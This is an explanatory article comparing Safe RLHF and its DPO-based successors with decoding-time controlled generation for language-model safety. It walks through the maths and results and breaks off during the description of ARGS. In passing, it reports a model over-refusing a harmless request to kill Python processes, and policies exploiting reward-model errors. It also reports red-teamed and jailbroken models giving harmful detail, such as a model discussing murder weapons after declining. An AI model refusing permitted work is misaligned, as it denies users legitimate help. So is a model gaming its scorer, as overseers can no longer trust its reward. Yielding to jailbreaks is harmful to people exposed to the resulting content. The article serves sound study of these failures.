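# Safe RLHF and controlled generation: training safety into a language model or steering it during decoding

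## What are the two strategies, and why compare them?

Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback) and controlled generation are two ways to make a large language model less likely to produce harmful text. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. Without further work, it may respond to a request for dangerous instructions as readily as to a request for a recipe. In Safe RLHF, developers train the model further, with an explicit limit on how harmful its responses may be on average. In controlled generation, they steer the model while it writes, without changing the model itself.

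### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a prompt x and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

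Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. The system chooses actions according to a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision in September 2026) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the complete response as a single action. The model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities.

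A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. It may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token. The loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes errors on the prompt tokens. The resulting model is usually the reference model, π_ref, meaning the model before safety alignment.

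Imitation only goes so far, because an example answer carries no information about which of two other answers is better, or about what to avoid. So developers also gather preference pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, turns such verdicts into scores. It assumes that each response has a score r and that

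P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance.

Developers fit the reward model to these verdicts. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r(x, y). Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), averaged over all pairs. The loss is close to zero when the winner, y_w, scores far above the loser, y_l, and grows when the model scores them in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding ten points to every score would not change it, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. This is harmless for ranking responses but a problem for setting a limit.

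Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Without a brake this goes wrong, since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and a strong optimiser will exploit its errors. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that help nobody, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they happen to raise the score. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of

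log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

This average is zero when the two models agree exactly. It is large when the new policy often produces responses to which the reference model gave little probability. The standard RLHF objective puts the two parts together:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further away to increase its reward, including reward the scorer gives by mistake. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

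All of these stages overwrite the model's weights. In the notation of *Safety Context Injection* (2026), training replaces the parameters θ with new ones, θ′, which produce every later response. A frozen model keeps θ unchanged. It always computes the same next-token probabilities for the same text, so anyone who wants different output must intervene while it runs or choose among its completed responses.

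### One request, three answers

Suppose a user wants to know which methods work best for car thieves. The user may be a car owner, a crime novelist, or someone who intends to steal a car. The table gives three possible answers, with scores invented for illustration. Reward measures helpfulness and cost measures harm. An answer with a positive cost is harmful.

| Answer | What the user receives | Reward | Cost |
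|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Specific steps and tools for particular cars | 3 | 4 |
| Partial help | A broad overview of well-known methods, with advice for owners | 2 | −1 |
| Refusal | A short apology | −1 | −3 |

OpenAI chose to give partial help with this question. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that the company's policy permits only a broad overview of commonly known methods. They trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. They argue that a plain comply-or-refuse rule is brittle. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained under such a rule, gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound at a distance, but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously.

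Models can also refuse harmless requests. In 2023, when a user wanted to kill all Python processes on a server, which means stopping some running programs, Claude 2.1 apologised and declined to recommend harming processes. Lambert reports that such refusals have since become less prominent. There is still a tension between helpfulness and safety, though.

There is some evidence that a single scorer fitted to people's overall preferences will not find the middle answer between refusal and full compliance by itself. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. Partial compliance, meaning general information without actionable detail, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusal. But participants liked full compliance best, even when the study had assigned them a malicious motive. The study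 also tested six reward models, which undervalued partial compliance and often favoured refusals. This evidence is limited, since the participants were playing roles and paid annotators work under guidelines that ordinary users never see.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the problem to the way responses are labelled. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful and a refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators will weigh them differently. When the researchers collected single verdicts, annotators agreed 61.65% of the time. When they asked about the two qualities separately, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The gain is modest, and the responses came from a small 2023 model, but quality checks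 also favoured separate labels. Researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected and less than 80% of the combined ones.

Dai and colleagues therefore train a cost model, c(x, y), alongside the reward model, using comparisons of harmfulness and yes-or-no safety labels. The labels give zero a meaning, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not: harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below. A developer needs a fixed point like this to set a limit on harm and know what the number means.

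With two scores, there may also be no single best answer. In the table, no answer beats another on both. But a refusal that accused the user of planning a theft might be exactly as safe as the short apology and less helpful, so there would be no reason to prefer it. The same reasoning applies to whole policies, judged by their average reward and average cost over many prompts. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy is better on one objective without being worse on another. There are usually many such policies, some more helpful and others safer, and Pareto-optimality doesn't determine which to choose.

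One way to choose is to subtract λ units of reward for each unit of cost, giving a total score of r − λc. With the numbers in the table, partial help scores highest for any λ between 0.2 and 1.5, full compliance scores highest below that range, and refusal scores highest above it. Combining several objectives into one number is called scalarisation, and the example shows how much the choice depends on the weight. The other way is to set a limit on cost. If the cost may not exceed zero, full compliance is ruled out and partial help is the most helpful answer left.

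### The two strategies

Safe RLHF imposes a limit during training. Developers fit a reward model and a cost model, fix a safety budget τ (the highest average cost they will accept), and use reinforcement learning to look for the most rewarding policy within that budget. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the problem compactly:

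maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ

The method still uses a multiplier, λ, but nobody has to guess its value in advance. During training, λ rises while the model's average cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is safely below it. Dual optimisation is the search for the multiplier at which the best policy just meets the limit. Training produces a new set of weights that runs like any other model, without a separate scorer.

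Controlled generation keeps π_ref frozen and steers its output during decoding. The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, draws N complete responses, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Token-level guidance acts before the response is complete, using a score for the text so far to raise or lower the probability of each candidate for the next token. Other methods shift the network's hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer) along a direction that separates safe from harmful text. The developer can restore the original model by switching the steering off. Researchers also use the terms inference-time, decoding-time and test-time alignment to mean much the same thing.

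### The trade-off as its critics state it

*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) compares the two strategies in an appendix. According to the paper, Safe RLHF enforces its constraints during training but requires resource-intensive fine-tuning and dual optimisation. Decoding-time methods avoid this, but they either collapse all objectives into one axis or run several evaluators for every response, and neither kind handles gradient conflicts. (A gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights most increases an objective. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, so that a small step along one makes the other objective worse.) The paper also objects that steering through hidden states reduces alignment to a single direction, and that adding directions for other values leads to unstable trade-offs.

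They call the strategies "complementary" and do not argue that either should replace the other. But they also propose their own method, ProSocialAlign, which steers at test time and is meant to fill the gap they describe.

Other researchers describe similar trade-offs. Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers may have to repeat the retraining for each application or user population, or whenever safety requirements change, while inference-time methods typically optimise a single score that someone has balanced by hand. According to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), training costs grow with model size, whereas decoding-time methods add computation to each response and often make it less useful. *Safety Context Injection* adds that training may not keep pace with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).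 All three papers promote new methods, so their criticisms call for some caution. However, Dai and colleagues themselves list substantial financial costs among the limitations of Safe RLHF.

The trade-off is best treated as a set of claims to test, some of which look weaker than others. Whether fine-tuning is costly depends on the comparison, because a developer pays for it once per training run but pays for steering with every response. Dual optimisation adjusts only a single number, and Chittepu and colleagues show that, for an idealised policy, a binary search can find it. If Safe RLHF is expensive, the labelling and the reinforcement learning are more likely causes.

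The criticism about collapsing objectives into one axis also partly applies to Safe RLHF. At any given moment in training, it maximises reward minus λ times cost, although it adjusts λ in response to a stated budget. The point about gradient conflicts needs interpretation, since a frozen model receives no weight updates. A conflict can arise only when someone trains the scorers or, in a looser sense, when two scorers favour different next tokens.

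The appendix includes no measurements to support its comparison. In their main experiments, Banerjee and colleagues compare ProSocialAlign with prompting, variants of their method and other test-time techniques, but not with a model trained with Safe RLHF.

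## How does Safe RLHF train a safety limit into the model?

Safe RLHF builds the limit into a model's weights in three stages. Annotators label responses separately for helpfulness and harm, researchers fit a scorer to each set of labels, and reinforcement learning then trains the model under the safety budget. Researchers have since mostly tried to reduce the compute the third stage needs or make it more stable.

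### From labels to a cost score

Dai and colleagues' annotators worked in two steps. They first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including financial crime, self-harm and violations of privacy, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Early consultations suggested that annotators might struggle to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so the researchers wrote two guides with many examples, and they kept only 70 of about 200 candidate annotators after a test. Even then, annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the comparisons, and the noise in these labels carries over into the scorers.

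The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model uses the harm comparisons, in which y_w is now the *more harmful* response of the two. Each response also has a sign s, which is +1 if the annotators marked it harmful and −1 if they marked it safe. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ( c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l) ) − log σ( s_w · c(x, y_w) ) − log σ( s_l · c(x, y_l) )

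The first term is the ranking loss again. The remaining terms apply to each response separately. A harmful response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while a harmful response with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Training therefore moves the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues justify the boundary with an imaginary response, y₀, that sits on the line between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a real response with cost c is more harmful than y₀ with probability σ(c − 0) = σ(c). A response with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being more harmful than y₀, and one with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance. Nobody has to write y₀, because each safe-or-harmful label is treated as the result of comparing a response with it.

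Any limit on cost applies to the cost model's scores, which are sometimes wrong. On test data, the first cost model ranked 74.47% of pairs as the annotators had and put 95.62% of responses on the correct side of zero. The share on the correct side dropped to 84.54% in the second round and 85.88% in the third, so about one response in seven was on the wrong side.

Both parts of the cost model's loss matter. Harmlessness improved much less when the researchers replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier. Without the classification terms, the training procedure has no way to measure whether the language model exceeds the safety limit.

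### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

The goal that Dai and colleagues start from is strict (equation 9 in their paper):

maximise E[ r(x, y) ], subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model generates

Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce this. A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to any string of tokens, so some harmful response always remains possible, and nobody can score them all. The researchers therefore put a limit on the average instead (equation 10):

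maximise E[ r(x, y) ], subject to E[ c(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

Developers choose d. Moving d to the other side of the inequality gives E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ −d, so the safety budget τ is −d. If d is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

The two problems can have different solutions, as the car-theft example shows. Full compliance had a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and partial help had a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. A limit of zero on the average cost allows some full compliance, which the same limit on every answer would rule out. A model that complied fully one time in five and gave partial help the rest of the time would have an average cost of zero and a higher average reward than one that always gave partial help. One reason to set d above zero is that this lowers the budget below zero, which leaves less room for full compliance.

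### How the multiplier moves

To solve the second problem, Dai and colleagues fold the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. With θ standing for the model's weights, the problem becomes

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of: −E[ r(x, y) ] + λ · ( E[ c(x, y) ] + d )

The inner step maximizes the expression over λ for fixed weights. If the average cost is over budget, the bracket after λ is positive, so raising λ increases the expression without limit. If the average cost is under budget, the bracket is negative, so the maximum is at λ = 0. The outer step then minimizes this maximum over the weights. Only weights that keep the average cost within budget give a finite maximum, and among those, the ones with the highest reward make it smallest.

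Training alternates between a small change to the weights and a small change to λ. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, updates the weights. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the two scorers rate each complete response. For each token, PPO then estimates how much better or worse the result was than expected, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. PPO stops rewarding further change once that probability has moved by about 10% in one update, which limits the effect of any single unusual batch.

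Safe RLHF makes these estimates separately for reward and for cost. It subtracts λ times the cost estimate from the reward estimate and divides the result by 1 + λ. Reward and cost count equally when λ is 1, and cost counts for three-quarters when λ is 3. Without the division, increasing λ would also make the updates larger. Safe RLHF applies half of the KL penalty, which the equations above leave out, to the reward and half to the cost, so after the division the penalty's strength doesn't depend on λ.

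The rule for the multiplier is in an appendix to the paper:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · ( average cost + d )

The average cost here is a moving average over recent batches, and α is a learning rate. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero.

In the second round of the experiment, the budget was −3, α was 0.04 and λ started at 0.5. Suppose the average cost is 2, which is 5 over budget. The logarithm of λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1, so λ goes from 0.50 to 0.55. If the cost has not changed by the next update, λ rises to 0.62. Harmful responses now lose more of their score, so PPO makes them less likely. Suppose the average cost then falls to −5, which is 2 under budget. λ drops to 0.59, and helpfulness regains some weight. The multiplier λ stops changing only when the average cost equals the budget or when λ is close to zero.

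Under this formula, λ changes slowly when it is small. At λ = 0.01, exceeding the cost limit by 5 would raise λ by only 0.2% per update. A model that had stayed well within the limit for a long time could therefore become more harmful for quite a while before the penalty grew large enough to counteract this.

### The Beaver experiments

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts. The model is tiny and weak by current standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

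Safe RLHF ran the whole procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round involved gathering new responses, having them labelled, training new scorers and running the reinforcement learning. The model from one round became the reference model for the next, so the model could move further from Alpaca under the KL penalty than it could have in a single round. The budget was 0 in the first round and −3 in the others.

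From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model by hand (red-teaming) and added the successful prompts to the data. They found that Beaver-v1, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, declined to answer and then discussed which weapons would suit. It could also write a program that judged government officials by race, although it would not make such a judgement when asked directly.

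On the researchers' own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators marked harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. The researchers also summarised pairwise comparisons as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Beaver-v3 gained 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness when people judged the responses, and 244.91 and 268.31 when GPT-4 did. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons.

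These large improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also used new labels and scorers. The later rounds also added new attack prompts, a tenth of which went into the evaluation set. Ordinary RLHF with three rounds of red-teaming might have achieved part of the same drop.

A narrower test compared the moving multiplier with fixed ones. The researchers trained models to maximise r − νc with seven values of the weight ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF. The researchers attribute Safe RLHF's advantage to the moving multiplier, which shrinks once the model is safe enough. They report the same pattern in the third round,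 when the model became more helpful and mostly stayed as harmless as before.

### Replacing reinforcement learning

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that alternating updates may not converge, even when the underlying problem is well behaved. The car-theft example illustrates why. When λ is just below 0.2, full compliance has the highest combined score, so the average cost goes over budget and λ rises. Once λ passes 0.2, partial help scores highest, so the average cost falls below budget and λ drops again. A model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would switch between the two forever. A KL penalty softens the switch by keeping some probability on both answers, but the policy and the multiplier can still oscillate. PPO adds its own instability and is sensitive to its settings.

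Most successors therefore replace PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also dates from 2023. DPO fine-tunes a model on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. The substitution works because, for the best policy under a KL penalty, this term differs from the reward only by an amount that is the same for every response to a prompt. That amount cancels out when the loss compares two responses. The policy therefore replaces the reward model, and training resembles supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

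To account for safety, DPO would need pairs in which the winner has the higher value of r − λc for a given λ, but annotators have ranked responses only by helpfulness and, separately, by harm. Much of the difference between the successors is in how they deal with this mismatch.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, keep Safe RLHF's objective and its reward and cost models but relabel the preference data. For the current λ, they compute r − λc for both responses in each pair and use the Bradley-Terry probabilities of these scores to sample which response is preferred. They train with DPO on the relabeled pairs, measure the resulting model's average cost, and raise λ if that cost is over the limit or lower it if it is under. After several passes, they keep the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

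Their test used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Each model gave five responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and reward and cost scorers of the type Dai and colleagues used rated the responses. The limit on average cost was zero.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
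| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Constrained DPO with λ = 0.4 just met the limit and had a much higher reward than Beaver-v1. The comparison somewhat favors constrained DPO, because Beaver-v1 came from a different base model, was only the first of three rounds, and ended far below the limit. The costs of individual responses also varied widely around the average (±16.70 for λ = 0.4), so many must have been above zero. Constrained DPO avoids the instability of reinforcement learning and runs on modest hardware, but it still needs a reward model and a cost model, and it must retrain the language model for each new value of λ.

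### Finding the multiplier before training

The repeated training would be unnecessary if developers knew the right λ at the start. Huang and colleagues showed that they can calculate it. Their version of the constraint is relative to the reference model. They write g for safety, which is the cost with its sign reversed, and require the average safety score to improve by at least a margin b:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to E_π[ g(x, y) ] − E_ref[ g(x, y) ] ≥ b

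Let h(x, y) be the response's safety score minus the reference model's average and minus b. For any λ, the highest value that the penalised objective can reach is

D(λ) = β · E_x [ ln E_(y from π_ref) [ exp( ( r(x, y) + λ · h(x, y) ) / β ) ] ]

This is the dual function. It is convex, and its minimum over λ ≥ 0 gives the right multiplier, provided some policy can exceed the margin. The inner average is over responses from the *reference* model, so developers can sample and score these once, then find λ by gradient descent on one number, without training a language model. They can reuse the same scores to try other margins.

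In the experiment, the researchers drew 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated λ for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4. For each margin, they relabelled preference pairs with the combined score and ran DPO once. The trained models' safety gains were close to those predicted. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the method achieved more safety at a given level of helpfulness than Beaver-v1 or DPO trained on a single objective.

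The calculation needs at least about 100 samples per prompt. With fewer, λ came out too high, especially for strict margins. This is probably because the exponential in D(λ) gives most of the weight to a few exceptionally good responses, which a small sample tends to miss. The method still depends on the two scorers.

If the best λ is a constant known in advance, training with that constant should in theory do as well as training with a moving multiplier. Yet all seven fixed weights in the earlier comparison did worse than Safe RLHF. The right value may lie between two of those tested, or the movement of λ may have helped PPO find a better solution. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that a multiplier has to move.

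The calculation does have one gap. It finds the right λ for an idealised policy that can assign any probability to any response, while a real network with a fixed number of weights may be unable to match that policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, address this by going back to several passes. They keep the same objective and start from the λ that the one-shot method gives. Then they repeat two steps:

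1. Train the model with DPO for one epoch (one pass through the data) at the current λ.
2. Sample 64 responses to each of 600 prompts from the updated model, measure its actual safety gain, and raise λ if the gain is below b or lower it if the gain is above.

They tested margins from 3 to 9 on Alpaca-7B and trained with both methods for the same number of epochs. The one-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller margins and overshoot the larger ones. The iterative models came closer to the target at every margin and were more helpful at the same level of safety. These results are less favourable to one-shot training than Huang and colleagues' own, although the two teams share several members and used the same base model and scorers.

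A second experiment trained a Llama 2 model with two limits at once, one for harmlessness and one for humour. The trained models generally met both limits across 14 combinations, but stricter limits reduced helpfulness. It rose by 1.11 points when both required gains were 0.20 and fell by 0.02 when both were 1.00.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that their method comes close to the best constrained policy. The shortfall in reward and safety shrinks with the square root of the "parametrisation gap", a measure of how badly the network approximates the idealised policy. They prove a bound of the same order for one-shot training, however, so the evidence for repeated passes comes from the experiments. The method corrects errors in λ that one-shot training would leave in place, but it needs the reward and cost models, as well as new samples from the language model on every pass.

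### Doing without the scorers

Huang and colleagues also tried a second version of their method without explicit scorers. They train one model with DPO on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels, then use β log(π/π_ref) from each as a substitute score. This version did slightly worse than the one with explicit scorers, which the researchers attribute to errors in the two preliminary models. It also requires training a language model three times.

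Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, get by with two. They first train a helpful model, π_r, with ordinary DPO. For the second training, they rearrange the equations so that the data can be the harm comparisons just as the annotators made them. After cancelling the reference model, which appears twice, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( (β/λ) · { log [ π_r(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x) ] − log [ π_r(y_l | x) / π(y_l | x) ] } )

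where y_w is again the more harmful response. The loss falls when the new model π has lowered the probability of y_w, relative to the helpful model, by more than it has lowered that of y_l. The multiplier determines how far this should go. If one response costs one unit more than another, its log-probability should fall by an extra λ/β. A developer who already has a helpful model can skip the first training.

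The full algorithm then updates λ much as the others do. It estimates the average cost from repeated human judgements of whether the model's responses are safe, adds a multiple of that estimate to λ, and trains the model again. Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and any excess cost can become arbitrarily small with enough passes, enough judgements and preference data that covers the relevant responses well.

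The version they mainly tested is simpler. It fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, without dual optimisation, because collecting human judgements during training is expensive. Another version did update λ, but it used an existing cost model from the Safe RLHF project. After less than an hour of extra training, this version clearly improved on the model with λ = 2.

On prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, both versions still scored below Beaver-v3, so two years of simpler methods had not overtaken the original procedure on its own dataset, at least at this scale. This comparison is biased, however, because the scorers came from the same project as Beaver-v3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the new method beat every other method tested, including Beaver-v3.

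Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, go furthest in simplifying the procedure. They remove the multiplier altogether by returning to the strict goal that Dai and colleagues had set aside, in which every response must have a cost of zero or less. They treat any harmful response as having a reward of minus infinity, and the best policy then gives it a probability of zero. This also settles how to label the pairs. A safe response always beats a harmful one, whatever the difference in helpfulness, so the developer needs only the original helpfulness comparisons and a safe-or-harmful label for each response:

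- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is harmful and the other is safe, the two change places.
- If both are harmful, the pair is dropped.

In the car-theft example, an annotator might prefer full compliance to a refusal, and SafeDPO would reverse that pair. If the annotator preferred safe partial help to the refusal, SafeDPO would leave the pair unchanged, so the model can still learn which safe answers are more useful. SafeDPO then trains the model on the edited pairs with ordinary DPO. It doesn't need a reward model, a cost model or new samples during training.

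Kim and colleagues prove that the edited data leads to the same optimum as the strict goal, as long as the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt. The proof applies to an ideal policy, but a real model learns from a limited number of imperfectly labeled pairs and will still give some probability to harmful text.

In practice, Kim and colleagues subtract a margin, Δ, inside the loss whenever a safe response is paired with a harmful one, so that the model has to separate the two more widely. They prove that this leaves the optimum unchanged, because the ideal gap between safe and harmful responses is already infinite and subtracting a finite number makes no difference. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. That is compatible with the proof, since the reason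 for using the margin is practical.

The SafeDPO experiments covered models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, a wider range than the other successors tried. In slides for the 2026 conference where the paper appeared, Kim and colleagues describe the outcome as near-perfect safety, about 100%, with conservativeness as the drawback. The conservativeness follows from the design. SafeDPO has no harm budget or penalty weight that a developer could adjust to accept slightly more risk for much more helpfulness, and Δ can only make the model stricter. Du and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed SafeDPO, and they attribute SafeDPO's weaker results to inefficient learning about cost. Safe RLHF's cost model was built to distinguish mildly harmful responses from very harmful ones, which a yes-or-no label cannot do.

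## How does controlled generation steer a model without changing it?

SafeDPO and the other training methods change the model's weights. Controlled generation keeps the weights fixed and can act on complete responses, on next-token probabilities (using a score or a second model), or on hidden states (using steering directions). The scores, second models and steering directions still come from data, and usually from training.

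### Choosing among complete responses

Best-of-N sampling needs no access to the model's inner workings. From N complete responses, y₁ to y_N, it returns

y_best = argmax over i of r(x, yᵢ)

where argmax picks out the response with the highest score. To take harm into account, the developer replaces r with r − λc. Chittepu and colleagues calibrate λ to a safety budget beforehand and leave the sampling procedure as it is.

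With λ = 1, full compliance with the car-theft question scores −1, partial help scores 3 and refusal scores 2. Suppose the frozen model complies fully 60% of the time, gives partial help 30% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Best-of-4 then returns partial help 76% of the time and a refusal 11% of the time. It returns full compliance only when all four draws comply fully, which happens 13% of the time. With ten draws, this drops to 0.6%.

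However, the method can only return a response that the frozen model has written. If a jailbreak raised the rate of full compliance to 99%, all ten draws would fully comply about 90% of the time, and even a perfect scorer could not select a better response from them.

There is also a mathematical limit on how far best-of-N can move from the reference model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL divergence is at most

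log N − (N − 1)/N

If a developer draws n responses and keeps the one a scorer rates highest, the KL divergence from the model's original output distribution is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is 0.64 for four draws, 1.40 for ten and 3.62 for a hundred. The slow growth gives some protection against errors in the scorer, since the method can't push the model towards strange text it would almost never write. But a developer must also draw many more responses to get a modestly stronger effect.

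### Reweighting the next token

In token-level guidance, a scorer assigns a number, s, to the text so far with each candidate token v added to the end. Software combines this score with the frozen model's probability for v:

π(v | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(v | x, y_<t) × exp( w · s(x, y_<t, v) )

Here y_<t is the text so far and w sets the steering strength. The sign ∝ means the software divides the results by their total so they add up to 1.

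Suppose the response to the car-theft question so far is "Car thieves often", and only three tokens can come next. The probabilities and scores are invented.

| Next token | Where it tends to lead | Frozen probability | Score | Probability × e^score | New probability, w = 1 | New probability, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| use | Tools and techniques | 60% | −1 | 0.221 | 19% | 0.5% |
| target | Cars that owners leave unlocked | 30% | 1 | 0.815 | 72% | 97.9% |
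| get | Arrests | 10% | 0 | 0.100 | 9% | 1.6% |

The frozen model most often writes "use", but the steered model mostly writes "target". The probability of "get" falls slightly even though its score is zero, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

A large w steers more strongly but also magnifies errors in the scores. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, calculate how large this effect can be when the score is the estimated probability that the finished response will be safe. By their formula, if the estimates are off by up to 0.1 and w is 10, as much as 46% of the next-token probability can fall on different tokens than it would with accurate scores. They propose instead deleting tokens whose score is below a threshold. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large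 Language Models at Inference-Time*, track safety throughout decoding to make unsafe responses vanishingly rare.

### Why unfinished text is hard to score

To use the formula, developers need a way to compute s. They usually have a reward model trained on complete responses, but "Car thieves often use" is only the start of one. It might continue with a list of tools or with a warning about spare keys under the doormat, so a useful score has to reflect how the text is likely to end.

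In principle there is an exact answer. Suppose the developer wants each complete response to appear with a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(w · r(x, y)). The next-token probabilities that achieve this are

π*(v | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(v | x, y_<t) × Σ_z π_ref(z | x, y_<t, v) · exp( w · r(x, y_<t, v, z) )

where z runs over every possible way to finish the response after v. The sum is necessary because a token's probability is the total probability of all the complete responses that pass through it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, it would have about 10^470 terms, so nobody can compute it.

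Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that an ordinary reward model is not guaranteed to work as a guide when applied to unfinished text. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only complete responses, so a reward model can minimise it perfectly while giving any scores at all to unfinished ones. They describe an extreme case in which the score is zero until the last token and correct from then on. This reward model would rank complete responses perfectly, but the steered model would write exactly like the frozen one until the final token, because multiplying every probability by e⁰ changes nothing.

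Real reward models are neural networks that generalise from their training data, so their scores for unfinished text may still be informative, though only experiments can show how much.

### Applying an ordinary reward model anyway

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the shortcut. ARGS stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, and it works as follows:

1. Take the k tokens that the frozen model considers most likely.
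2. Add each of them to the text so far and score the result with an ordinary reward model.
3. Add w times this reward to the model's own score for the token, which is in effect the logarithm of its probability.
4. Pick the token with the highest total, or draw one at random with probabilities that depend on the totals.

In the example, with w = 1, the scores are log(0.6) − 1 = −1.51 for "use", log(0.3) + 1 = −0.20 for "target" and log(0.1) = −2.30 for "get". The greedy version picks "target" because it has the highest score. Sampling at the standard temperature of 1 gives the percentages in the table.

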